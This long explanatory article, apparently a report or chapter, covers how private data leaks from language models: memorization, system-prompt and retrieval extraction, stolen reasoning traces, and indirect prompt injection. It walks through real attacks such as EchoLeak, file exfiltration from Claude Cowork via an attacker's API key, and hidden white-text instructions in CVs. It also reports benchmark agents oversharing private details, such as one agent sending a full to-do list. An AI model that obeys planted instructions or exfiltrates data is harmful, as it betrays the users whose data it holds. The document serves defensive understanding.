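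Whether a model memorizes private text seems to depend partly on how much other text it was trained on and how often the private text was repeated. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted passages in small and large collections of text and trained otherwise similar models on them. Models trained on the smaller collection better memorized a password that appeared once. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data was generated, on average, about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once.

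On this evidence, a large model would probably not memorize one copy of the interview notes in its main training run well enough for anyone to extract them. That is less certain if the provider uses conversations in a later stage of training, with far less data and more than one pass over it. It is also less certain if the training data contains several copies of a private document. If 30 employees paste the same draft contract into their personal accounts, the provider may have 30 copies, with nothing to show that they came from the same company.

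### Finding the text and knowing it is real

A memorized document is of little use to an attacker who can't tell it apart from the model's other output. Savine describes the usual attack as two steps. The attacker generates many texts, then uses a membership inference attack to judge which of them were in the training data.

The test relies on models assigning higher probability to text they trained on. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so a lower value means the model assigned the text a higher probability. Stock phrases also have low perplexity, so the attacker compares the score with that of a second model that has not trained on the same data, or has less capacity to memorize it. Text that has low perplexity only under the first model is a good candidate for memorized training data.

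This requires token probabilities, which outsiders rarely get, and some providers also make the text harder to trace. Anthropic says in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* that it separates chats from the user's account before using them, and filters or obscures sensitive data. That helps less if the text itself identifies the person it describes, as interview notes do. The best-placed attacker is someone who already knows a good deal, such as a former employee who remembers the standard opening of the company's interview forms and some candidates' names. He could write a plausible prompt and recognize a genuine answer, but only if the model had memorized the notes.

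### Fine-tuning on private data

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own records has already completed the first two steps, keeping the text and training on it. The dataset is usually small enough to train on several times, so the conclusions about a single conversation among trillions of tokens don't apply here.

Savine fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with three passes over about 3,000 short descriptions of harmful drug reactions, taken from medical case reports and averaging 36 tokens each. Like many companies, he left the original weights unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones. The smallest set he tried had 262,144 weights, more than two for each of the dataset's roughly 110,000 tokens. A large model's main training run instead uses many tokens for each weight.

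He then tried to tell the training records from similar ones that the model had not trained on, using the original Llama model for comparison. The test's AUC, the probability that it picks the training record when given one of each kind, was between 0.68 and 0.83, depending on which part of the model he had adapted and how many weights he had added. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect test would score 1. Adding more weights increased memorization, up to a point.

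An AUC of 0.83 means that someone who already has a record can often tell whether it was in the dataset, not that an attacker can read 83% of the records. Confirming that a medical record was in the dataset may be harmful in itself, because a record's presence in a clinic's training data reveals that the person was a patient there.

Savine also tested whether the model would reproduce its training text. He replaced some of the records with copies of one, so that it occurred 16 times, and gave the model its first half. At a temperature of 0.1, a setting that makes the model choose its most probable tokens nearly every time, it reproduced the rest in full. At temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0, the longest matching run was about a fifth of the rest. These individual outputs show that 16 copies in a small dataset can be enough for a model to reproduce a record, but they don't measure how often records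 that occur once would leak. Duplicates are common in support tickets and medical notes that staff write from templates.

*Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* used the same general method to store users' information on purpose. A company should assume that anyone who can query a fine-tuned model may learn something about the records used to train it, and should give access only to people who are allowed to see those records. To make a customer-facing model answer in its house style, the company can write artificial training examples.

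A provider's contract can limit who may use a fine-tuned model. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, for instance, a model fine-tuned on a customer's data is solely for that customer's use, so strangers should have no access to it unless the customer builds a public product on it.

### Live keys in Common Crawl

In February 2025 the security company Truffle Security reported finding about 12,000 working passwords and API keys (codes that let one program use another's services) in Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that developers use to train language models. According to SC Media's *12K hardcoded API keys and passwords found in public LLM training data*, 63% of them appeared on more than one page, and one key appeared 57,029 times.

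The owners of these secrets had left them in web pages that anyone could open, so the secrets had none of the protection of a private conversation. Truffle found them by searching the collection directly. An attacker can do the same, which is cheaper and more reliable than querying a model and gives him the exact string. The finding proves that live secrets get into training data, but not that a model repeated any of them, although a key that occurs thousands of times is a plausible candidate for memorization. The owner of a leaked key can cancel it and issue a new one, while the author of a leaked memo has no equivalent remedy.

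### Removing and blocking private text

Because repetition is a strong cause of memorization, developers remove duplicates before training. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* that this made models produce memorized text about ten times less often. Deduplication doesn't protect text that occurs only once, and it may miss copies that differ slightly, such as 30 versions of a draft contract with different names filled in.

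Providers also filter the data. OpenAI, for example, takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information in its training datasets. Filters work best on things with a fixed format, such as card numbers. A sentence about a planned merger looks like any other sentence, and it is confidential only because of who wrote it and when. Malki and colleagues similarly think current technical defences fail to deal with the varied, context-dependent things people disclose to chatbots. They also report that no provider has widely adopted machine unlearning, a set of methods for removing particular data from a trained model, because the methods perform questionably on large models.

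A developer can teach a trained model to refuse requests for private text. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude not to repeat personal data that it may have picked up in training. Refusals reduce casual leaks, but a jailbreak can get past them, as it did in the experiments with whole books.

An output filter is a separate program that compares each answer with the training text and blocks a match. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2023) describes a filter that blocked every exact match, but the model still leaked memorized text with small changes of style or spelling. A looser filter would catch more of these altered copies but would also block legitimate answers. A filter can also reveal information, because an attacker who submits a guess and sees the answer blocked learns that the guess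 was probably right.

### Differential privacy

All of these methods try to stop leaks that their designers can foresee. The limit that differential privacy sets is more general. Imagine training the model twice, once with the record and once without it. For any outcome that someone might care about, such as the model revealing a particular number, the guarantee is

P(with record) ≤ e^ε × P(without record) + δ.

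Here ε (epsilon) sets how far the two probabilities may differ, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. Smaller values of both mean stronger privacy.

Suppose the record contains a random nine-digit number, and an attacker has one guess. If the model never trained on the record, his chance is one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹. With ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, training on it can raise his chance to at most

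e² × 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 7.5 × 10⁻⁹.

That limit is about seven and a half times the original chance, but still less than one in a hundred million. It applies to every possible attack, including those not yet invented, and would hold even if the developer published the weights. It doesn't stop an attacker from guessing repeatedly. With a million different guesses, his chance is one in a thousand without the record, and the limit is about 7.4 in a thousand with it. For a long document, which nobody could guess by chance, the first term is almost zero and the limit is close to δ.

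The usual way to achieve this is to change the training procedure, as Savine explains. Normally, the training program uses a batch of examples to work out how to adjust the model's weights. In the private version, it first calculates the adjustment that each example would cause on its own, then shrinks any that exceed a fixed limit. It adds the adjustments together, adds random noise in proportion to that limit, divides by the number of examples and updates the weights. No example can have a large effect, and the noise hides the small effect it does have. The noise also hides some of what the model should learn, especially about rare subjects, so quality falls unless the developer uses much larger batches and more computing power.

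In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a billion-weight model it had trained from scratch in this way. Its guarantee has ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, almost the values in the example. Google gave the model 50-token openings from its training data and detected no memorization. But training this way lowered the model's quality, which Google put at roughly the level of ordinary models from five years earlier, such as the 1.5-billion-weight version of GPT-2.

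VaultGemma's guarantee covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, perhaps two pages of text. It doesn't cover a person, a company or a fact that occurs in many sequences. For those, ε must be multiplied by the number of sequences, and δ also grows. If the nine-digit number occurs in ten sequences, ε becomes 20 and the limit on the attacker's chance rises from 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ to about 0.49. The true chance may be far lower, but the guarantee no longer rules out a leak. To protect its users' conversations, a provider would have to treat everything from one user as a single record, which requires more noise. Even then, a contract pasted in by 30 people would count 30 times.

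## What can the users of an assistant get out of its context?

Differential privacy protects training records, but not a document that software pastes into the model's context. The full text is part of the model's input, so an attacker only has to get the assistant to repeat it. This works even if the attacker doesn't know how the document begins and the model never memorized it. The attacker may be an ordinary user, such as a customer of a support chatbot or an employee with access to the company's assistant.

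### Why an instruction to keep a secret isn't access control

A file server checks a user's identity against a list of permitted users before it opens a file, so someone who isn't on the list can't get the file by rewording the request. Suppose an assistant's context contains a confidential price list and an instruction not to reveal it. The model receives both, along with the user's question, as one sequence of tokens. The instruction makes the model less likely to reveal the prices, but no separate step checks who is asking, and the prices can still influence every answer.

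If the model refuses a direct request, the user can ask for a summary, a translation, or an order form with the prices filled in. The user can also narrow down a price by repeatedly asking whether the product costs more than a certain amount. If the price is a whole number of pounds from 1 to 1,024, ten truthful yes-or-no answers are enough to find it. Many honest customers ask similar questions, so a rule that blocked them all would make the assistant useless.

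A user may be able to recover an assistant's hidden instructions without asking about them. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) describes an earlier method, output2prompt, that reconstructs them from the assistant's responses to a fixed set of inputs. Some operators add a filter that scores each question for signs of an extraction attempt. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), these filters work well on naive attempts made in a single question, but less well when the attacker spreads the attempt over several turns and adapts to the answers.

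### The operator's hidden instructions

The company that runs an assistant usually starts the context with a system prompt, a set of instructions that users don't see. It may give the assistant a name, set rules for what it can discuss and describe its tools. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, built an agent that tries to extract system prompts from other models by talking to them. They gave it 14 kinds of single request and 14 ways to build up to a request over several turns, with up to 20 attempts per model. The agent chose its next method by the score

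success rate + √2 × √(ln *N* / *n*),

where *N* is the number of attempts so far and *n* is the number that used this method. The second term is larger for methods the agent has rarely tried, so it doesn't settle too early on one that happened to work.

Zheng and colleagues report success on all 41 commercial models they tested, 33 of them with a single request. But success meant only that the answers agreed with each other. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and required an average similarity of at least 0.7 between attempts, where identical texts score 1. Only 2% of the extractions were word for word. Another 29% contained detailed, specific rules, and 68% gave little more than the model's identity and general guidelines about being helpful and harmless. A model could produce such guidelines from its training alone.

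An attacker who can't see the real prompt must rely mainly on whether the answers agree, which can mislead him. Of the 41 models tested, the answers from 11 gave the wrong company as the developer, and six of those never produced the right one, even when the agent varied its questions. The researchers acknowledge that their score measures agreement rather than accuracy when there is no known prompt to compare with.

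The evidence is better when the real prompt is known. The agent's version of the Grok prompt had a similarity of 0.89 to the one xAI had published. Zheng and colleagues gave four models known system prompts and measured how closely the agent's versions matched them. The average similarity was 0.719 with no protection, 0.676 with a simple instruction not to reveal the prompt, and 0.587 with a long description of the attack methods and advice on how to respond to each. For Claude Opus 4.5, the simple instruction made the extraction slightly more accurate.

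A vague description of the right subject can score well above zero, so these scores don't mean the agent recovered 60% or 70% of the text. They do show that telling a model to keep its prompt secret makes little difference. How much an extraction matters depends on what is in the prompt. xAI evidently thought it could publish its prompt safely, but an operator who puts a password in a system prompt has to assume a persistent user can get it. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* proposes judging an extraction by how much it helps with a further attack, such as hijacking the assistant's task.

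### The documents behind a retrieval system

An assistant that answers questions about a large collection can't fit all of it into its context, so, like the interview application, it retrieves only passages that match the question. The software compares the question's embedding with each passage's and picks the few passages that are most similar. The user can't browse the collection, but each question gives him access to a few more passages, and with enough different questions he can copy much of it.

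*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical attack query into two parts. One part steers the search towards passages the attacker hasn't seen yet, and the other tells the model to reproduce whatever the search found. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that multiplying the success rates of the two parts gives a good estimate of total leakage. In one test on GPT-5.1, the attack's queries retrieved 85.7% of the passages they could have retrieved, and the model repeated retrieved text in response to 99% of the queries. The product is 84.8%, and the measured leakage was 83.2%.

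Zhang and colleagues tested six published attacks on 14 models, with 200 queries per attack. Their four collections included emails from the energy company Enron. The attack that did so well against GPT-5.1 leaked 88.3% on the same emails with Gemini 3 Flash but only 6.8% with DeepSeek-V3. Another attack leaked 64.4% with DeepSeek-V3 and 3.3% with GPT-5.1. A low score for one attack is therefore weak evidence that an assistant is safe, because an attacker can try the others. Models that were better at following instructions also tended to leak more, so a more capable model may make the problem worse.

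The percentages are relative to the maximum number of passages that 200 queries could have produced, not to the whole collection. If each query retrieves five passages, that maximum is 1,000 different passages, and a score of 88.3% means the queries produced 883 of them. That would be most of a small product manual but a tiny part of a large company's email.

An attacker can also use ordinary-looking questions instead of suspicious instructions. *Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this systematically. As answers come in, it maps the things they mention and the connections between them, then looks for gaps. If a support assistant has explained the fixes for two software faults but not for a third, the program asks about the third. Within 1,000 questions, the victim system had drawn on an average of 66.8% of the documents in its collection, and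 the highest figure was 84.4%.

This works well for a mathematical reason. Each new question tends to reveal fewer new documents as the attacker covers more of the collection. For problems of this kind, always choosing the question with the largest expected gain achieves on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best possible strategy would with the same number of questions. A real attacker can't calculate the gain exactly because he can't see which documents the system retrieved. Yao and colleagues' program estimates it from how much its map grows.

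Their measure counts a document as covered once the system has used it for an answer, even if the answer revealed only one sentence of it. Coverage also depends on the size of the collection. If each question retrieves ten documents, 1,000 questions can cover at most 10,000 documents, or 1% of a collection of a million.

Qi and colleagues tested six attacks against four defences, each of which had a gap.

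| Defence | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking suspicious questions | A language model rejects questions that seem intended to extract text | Misses ordinary-looking questions |
| Similarity threshold | The software ignores passages that match the question poorly | A strict threshold also excludes useful passages |
| Instruction not to reveal private text | The operator adds it to the system prompt | Ordinary-looking questions are less likely to trigger a refusal |
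| Summarising | The model must summarise only what the question requires | Facts can still come out in other words |

Summarising prevented most exact copying. In a test on Vietnamese medical questions, it reduced one attack's score for word-for-word overlap from 100 to about 4. Ordinary-looking questions scored only about 2 even without a defence. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) also reports that such questions recover text much less faithfully than explicit extraction does. Preventing exact copying protects a publisher concerned mainly with the wording of a licensed manual, but a paraphrase can still reveal a patient's confidential diagnosis.

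To check whether the assistant made up an answer, an attacker can start a new conversation and ask for the same facts in a different way. Names and figures from a retrieved passage should stay the same, while invented ones are more likely to change. The attacker can also test the assistant on a document he has already seen. These checks are imperfect but easier than checking text extracted from a model's weights, because the assistant can look up the same passage again.

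Extraction has worked on real products as well as in laboratories. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier studies of custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people build with their own instructions and files. One study got data from 25 custom GPTs with no more than two queries each. Another found that 618 of 1,331 custom GPTs exposed a total of 3,645 files, including internal audit records from a bank. Files that anyone can get from an assistant with two questions should be treated as public, but these were exposed because someone had attached them to an assistant that strangers could use.

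### Memories of other sessions and users

Some agents store past requests with their solutions, then add similar cases to the context as examples. If all users share the store, one person's question can bring another person's request into the context. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) presents MEXTRA, an attack that extracts these records using only ordinary queries. Asking such an agent to repeat its context works poorly, because the context also contains a lot of text about the task and the agent's final output may be an action instead of an answer. The attacker therefore has to ask specifically for the stored records and get them into whatever the agent outputs.

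Users of commercial products don't usually share a memory. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), production systems tie each user's memory to a unique identifier, so a search for one user doesn't return another's records. The attack in that study uses a malicious tool and leaves this separation intact, so the threat comes from outsiders rather than fellow users. If the whole team shares one memory, a colleague of the person who keeps the interview notes may be able to retrieve them by asking his own assistant, but he can't if the notes are in a separate memory.

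### Encrypted reasoning

Many models now write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and this text can become part of the context for later turns. Providers hide it, partly because competitors could use it to train their own models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return it to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software sends back with the next request so that the provider doesn't have to store the reasoning between requests.

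*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) found that a provider would accept an encrypted reasoning block in a different conversation, from a different customer, and often for a different model. Each provider appeared to use a single key for all its customers. The researchers took blocks produced by highly capable models and sent them to weaker models from the same provider, which were easier to persuade to write out the contents. They didn't have to break the encryption, because the provider decrypted the block for whoever sent it. Claude Fable 5 was the only Claude model they tested whose blocks didn't work with any other model.

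Providers charge for reasoning by the token and report how many tokens the model used. The researchers had no original text to check against, so they compared the length of the recovered text with the reported number. The two matched closely for most of the 120 programming problems. This suggests that the recovered text was largely complete, though a matching length can't confirm every word.

An attacker could also use this method on other people's data, because developers often publish logs of their agents' work with the encrypted blocks still in them. Panfilov and colleagues collected logs of 6,708 sessions and decoded 315,320 blocks, recovering 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials. Many of the personal details belonged to people invented for tests, but sessions from real users contained 62 API keys and 33 passwords. Sensitive data appeared in 0.3% of the blocks and 4.9%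 of the sessions.

Some of this information appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. It may have come from the agent's memory, or the user may have deleted it from the readable text before publishing the log. This often happened when a user asked the model to clean up a session before sharing it. In its hidden reasoning, the model would list the secrets it had to remove, and the user could not read that reasoning to check it.

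The researchers estimated that decoding 10,000 long reasoning traces would have cost about $720, or about seven cents each, and required only an ordinary customer account. This comes close to the literal version of the rule, but the attacker also needed a copy of the block, so he couldn't get a stranger's reasoning from a model if the stranger had kept his logs private.

The attack no longer seems to work. Panfilov and colleagues told the providers about it before publishing, and afterwards they could not repeat it. Willison (2026) concluded from their account that the providers had fixed the flaw. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that providers either keep the reasoning on their own servers or bind each block to one user and conversation, so that the block is useless anywhere else. They advise people who publish logs to delete the blocks if the agent had access to anything private.

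### Disclosure that nobody attacked for

An assistant can also reveal confidential information when everyone involved is honest. Researchers often analyze these cases with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, because labeling information "secret" or "public" doesn't explain what goes wrong. The theory holds that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. Whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the kind of information, the people involved and the terms on which they share it. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may properly share with a doctor but would not expect a bank's loan officer to see.

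*AgentCIScope* (2026) gives an example much like the interview notes. A human resources employee asks an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to send a candidate update using information from Gmail and Google Docs, and the agent discloses information it should have left out. In the study, agents protected explicit identifiers, such as credit card numbers, far better than details that are sensitive only in context, such as personal preferences. The filters that providers apply to training data have much the same weakness.

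In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) measured how often this happens. They tested 15 agents on 117 everyday tasks involving personal apps such as a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list. For each task, they specified which facts the agent's message had to include and which it had to leave out. On average, the agents included everything necessary in 68.8% of tasks and disclosed something inappropriate in 67.9%. Twelve of the 15 leaked in more than half of tasks.

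An agent that refuses every task never leaks, so the raw leak rate can be misleading. Goel and Gurevych therefore also calculate the leak rate among tasks the agent attempted, by dividing the raw rate by one minus the refusal rate. For GPT-5.4, this is 18.8% / (1 − 0.419), or 32.4%.

| Model | Included everything required | Leaked | Refused | Leaked when it attempted the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
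| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 41.9% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 46.2% | 15.4% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

The most useful agent also leaked the most, but Claude Opus 4.7 shows that an agent can be both useful and fairly discreet. It still made mistakes. In a further test, where it operated the apps itself, a user said that Nora wanted a status update and asked it to send her the remaining items on his to-do list. It sent all 12, including errands involving a plumber, a vet and a dry-cleaner. A human assistant would probably have guessed that she only wanted to hear about work.

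These rates don't predict how often agents leak in normal use. Goel and Gurevych created the tasks with a program that searched for situations in which other models completed the task and leaked, so the tasks are unusually difficult. They recommend using the results to compare agents. The example with GPT-6 Astra shows that a newer model can still make this kind of mistake, but one example isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

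*CI-Work* (2026) found similar problems in simulated office work, with violation rates from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.87% for Grok-3. Agents that conveyed more of the necessary information tended to leak more. They leaked more to superiors than to subordinates, and generally more to colleagues than to people outside the company. A company that checks only its outgoing email would therefore miss many of these leaks.

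Better instructions helped when Goel and Gurevych tried three on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. One required the agent to name the recipient and work out what would be appropriate for that person before writing. It reduced the average leak rate among attempted tasks from 51.7% to 16.2% and raised the share of messages with all the required information from 63.2% to 86.3%. A separate model that edited the finished messages also reduced leaks, but it removed so much that only 22.5% of them still contained everything required.

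The instructions about recipients worked better than instructions to keep a system prompt secret because nobody was trying to defeat them. An agent that overshares by accident needs a reminder of what is appropriate. But a user who wants the system prompt will keep rephrasing the request until the instruction to keep it secret fails.

### Checking permission before text enters the context

The reliable way to keep a document from a user is to keep it out of any context he can query. The retrieval software has to check whether he may read a passage before adding it, because the model can't enforce that restriction afterwards. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives the example of a medical assistant that is asked a general question about the side effects of radiation therapy and includes details from a patient's confidential record in its answer. If the search had excluded records this user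 wasn't allowed to open, the assistant couldn't have revealed those details, however he worded the question.

Many assistants search through a single account that can read everything, which is convenient to set up. But if such an assistant serves the whole company and doesn't check each user's permissions, every employee can use it to read the interview notes, including those without access to the folder. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy risks in retrieval systems, traces leaks to failures of internal access control as well as to exposure to outsiders. Software can check permissions without relying on the model's judgment, though enforcing them across many data sources takes some care.

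Checking the user's permissions doesn't prevent an agent from accidentally oversharing, because the user may be allowed to see everything in the context when the recipient of the agent's message is not. Software can reduce this risk by giving the agent only what the task requires. For example, an agent proposing a meeting time needs the user's free times but not the titles of the user's appointments.

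## How can an outsider make an agent send data out?

An outsider can use indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that the agent will read during its normal work. The outsider needs no account and never talks to the assistant. Checking permissions before text enters the context keeps documents from users who have no right to read them, but it doesn't stop this attack, because the agent that fetches the document and sends it out is working for someone who is authorised to read it.

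### The attack step by step

Suppose the man with the interview notes now uses an agent that can read his email and files and open web pages. A candidate emails him a CV containing instructions for any AI system that opens it, written in white text on a white background so that a human reader won't notice them. The instructions are to find the notes on the other candidates, then open a specific web address with the contents of those notes added to the end.

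The attack begins only when the man asks his agent to summarise the week's applications. The agent opens the CV, and its full text enters the context, including the white letters. If the model follows the planted instructions, it searches the notes, which it has permission to do, builds the address and opens it with its ordinary browsing tool. The address leads to the candidate's server, which logs the full address requested, so the candidate can read the notes there. The man gets his summary and may never notice the extra request.

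An attacker needs a way to place text, a task that makes the victim's agent read it, and a channel that carries data to a place the attacker can see. The attacker can't start the task but can plant the text where an agent will find it during common tasks. A request to summarise a web page may be enough. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes how security researcher Johann Rehberger started with such a request and got Anthropic's coding agent to run an attacker's code.

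### Why a model follows planted text

In December 2025 David C explained the weakness for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. His example is also a CV, with hidden text that tells a recruiter's system to approve the candidate for interview.

He compares the attack with SQL injection, which is nearly 30 years old. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. On a badly written website, an attacker can type SQL into a form and the database will run it. Developers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which keep the user's input separate from the command.

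Language models have no built-in way to separate instructions from data, because they receive everything in the context as one sequence of tokens. Developers can train a model to give some instructions priority, mark which parts of the context are data, or run a program that looks for planted instructions. David C points out that these methods all try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He expects them to make attacks harder but thinks they may never stop attacks entirely.

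David C suggests thinking of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for him. Here, the candidate can't open the folder of notes, so he gets the agent to open it for him. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that they can't fully fix a language model, so they should plan for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

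For this reason, nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore planted text. Still, models refuse many such instructions, and several of the attacks described here worked only after the researchers had rewritten their text repeatedly.

Indirect prompt injection also differs from the jailbreaks researchers used to extract books, because its victim is the user, who may have done nothing unusual.

### The lethal trifecta

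The lethal trifecta consists of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. If any of the three is missing, this kind of theft fails. Planted text could still cause other harm, such as a distorted summary or a deleted file.

A single tool can supply more than one of the three things that together let an outsider steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Access to a mailbox provides the first two, since anyone who knows the address can write to it. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The connector could read private code, read public problem reports that an attacker might have written, and publish proposed changes. Users can also create the combination by connecting separate tools, and the maker of each tool may not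 know about the others.

Willison lists more than a dozen products that researchers had attacked in this way since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack, Amazon Q and several from Google. He notes that vendors usually responded by closing the exit through which the data left, because they had no reliable way to stop the model from following the planted text. The table shows how seven of these attacks met the attacker's three requirements.

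| Attack | Where the attacker placed text | Task that read it | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, on Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | A question about work | Address of an image |
| File theft from Claude Cowork | Document that the user uploaded | Analysis of a folder of files | Anthropic's own API |
| Novee's attack on a coding pipeline | Description of a proposed code change | Automatic handling of the proposal | Public reply |
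| ContextLeak | Description of a tool | Any task | The tool's input |
| ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT | Email | Research report on the user's inbox | Address with the data added |
| ZombieAgent, on ChatGPT | Email | Any task involving Gmail | Series of fixed addresses |
| Letter-by-letter browsing in Claude | Website | A request that led Claude to the site | Series of links |

### Image and link addresses

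Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read an employee's email and the company files the employee may open. In January 2025, Aim Security found that an outsider could steal some of this material by sending the employee a single email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how the attack got past three defences in turn.

Microsoft used a program to detect emails with planted instructions. The attackers worded their instructions as an ordinary business request to the human recipient, and the program let the email through. They also told the agent not to mention the email in any answer, so the victim would not see where the instructions had come from.

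Next, the attackers needed a way to send the data out. Copilot couldn't send email, but it could put a link in its answer, with confidential data in the link's address. Microsoft's filter removed external links from answers, but it recognised only the most common way of writing them. An author can also put the address on a separate line and refer to it from the text, and the filter missed links written that way.

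The user would still have had to click the link, so the attackers had Copilot write the address as the source of an image instead. A browser loads images automatically and therefore requests the address, including the data, as soon as the answer appears.

The last defence was a list of domains from which the browser would load images. The attackers' domain wasn't on it, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and that service would fetch any address it was given. The browser sent its request to Microsoft, and Microsoft's server forwarded the data to the attackers.

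The flaw exposed whatever Copilot could retrieve for that employee. Microsoft rated it 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim published the details in June, and reported no known attacks on customers.

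Others had demonstrated similar leaks before EchoLeak, and Aim's researchers stole no customer's data, so Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection that led to actual data theft from an AI product in use. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, Copilot, which was discovered in February 2024 and fixed by Microsoft that July. A malicious email could make Copilot search the inbox and hide the results in a link as invisible characters. Unlike EchoLeak, this attack required the victim to click the link.

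Images remained a problem after EchoLeak. In May 2026 Willison wrote about a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could send messages to its user's own inbox without asking for approval. The message stayed in the user's account, but it could contain an image from an outside server, and opening the message would send data to that server. The data could include ready-made download links for the user's OneDrive files, which would let the attacker download them.

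### A trusted domain that the attacker can also use

An obvious defence against these attacks is an allowlist, which limits the domains an agent may contact. Its value depends on who else can use those domains. The software company Salesforce had an expired domain on the allowlist for its Agentforce assistant, and researchers from Noma Security registered it, as Willison reported in September 2025. They put instructions in a public form for sales enquiries, and when an employee asked the assistant about the enquiry, the assistant sent customers' email addresses to the researchers' server. Salesforce corrected the list and stopped the assistant from producing links to untrusted domains.

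The same weakness can exist when the domain's owner is trustworthy. Claude Cowork is an Anthropic agent that works on a folder of the user's files. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose network access Anthropic restricts to a short list of domains. The list has to include Anthropic's own API, because the product can't work without it. But anyone can open an Anthropic account, and the API lets a request upload files to whichever account its key belongs to.

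PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the attack in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork. In the demonstration, the user connects a folder of property documents, then uploads a Word file he found online, thinking it is a guide for the task. The Word file contains instructions in white one-point type, along with the attacker's API key. Without asking for approval, Claude uploads the largest file in the folder, a loan estimate with financial details and parts of social security numbers, to the attacker's account. The attacker can then ask Claude questions about the stolen file.

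PromptArmor used Haiku, a small Claude model, for this demonstration. In a second demonstration, the larger Claude Opus 4.5 sent out customer records in the same way. Neither PromptArmor nor Anthropic describes any real victims.

Rehberger had found this exit three months earlier, in the tool that runs code for Claude's chat application. *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes how he used it to copy a past conversation to his own account. He could send up to 30 megabytes per file this way. He reported it on 25 October 2025, and Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, then acknowledged five days later that this was a mistake. The exit was still open when Cowork came out.

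Anthropic has since closed this gap in Cowork by adding a program inside the virtual machine that checks each request to the API, according to its *How we contain Claude across products*. The program passes only requests that carry the machine's own temporary credential, so a request with an attacker's key fails. The check has to run inside the machine because the servers can't tell a Cowork request from any other customer's. Anthropic's engineers concluded that an allowlist entry is a "capability grant", because approving a domain approves everything that anyone can do through it.

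Some domains are inherently bad choices for an allowlist. Willison reported that in November 2025 PromptArmor showed that Antigravity, a Google tool for programmers, let its agent visit webhook.site by default. That site is designed to let anyone create an address and see every request sent to it.

### Output that a coding pipeline publishes

An agent can leak data by posting it publicly, without connecting to the attacker. Many software projects on GitHub accept proposed changes from anyone, and some now use an agent to handle them. The agent reads the description of the change, runs commands to investigate, and posts a reply on the project's public page. It may have access to the passwords and keys that the project's automated processes use.

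Elad Meged of Novee Security wrote a proposal that looked like a tidy bug report but included commands for the agent to run. He tested the coding pipelines of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the companies' own projects, with default settings, and Anthropic's pipeline revealed secrets. Help Net Security reported his findings in July 2026 in *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*.

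Meged attributes the leak to two decisions that each looked reasonable. One part of the software approved a command because the command only read information. Another part posted the result publicly, as it did with every result. A secret posted this way is literally public, since everyone can see the page where the attacker reads it.

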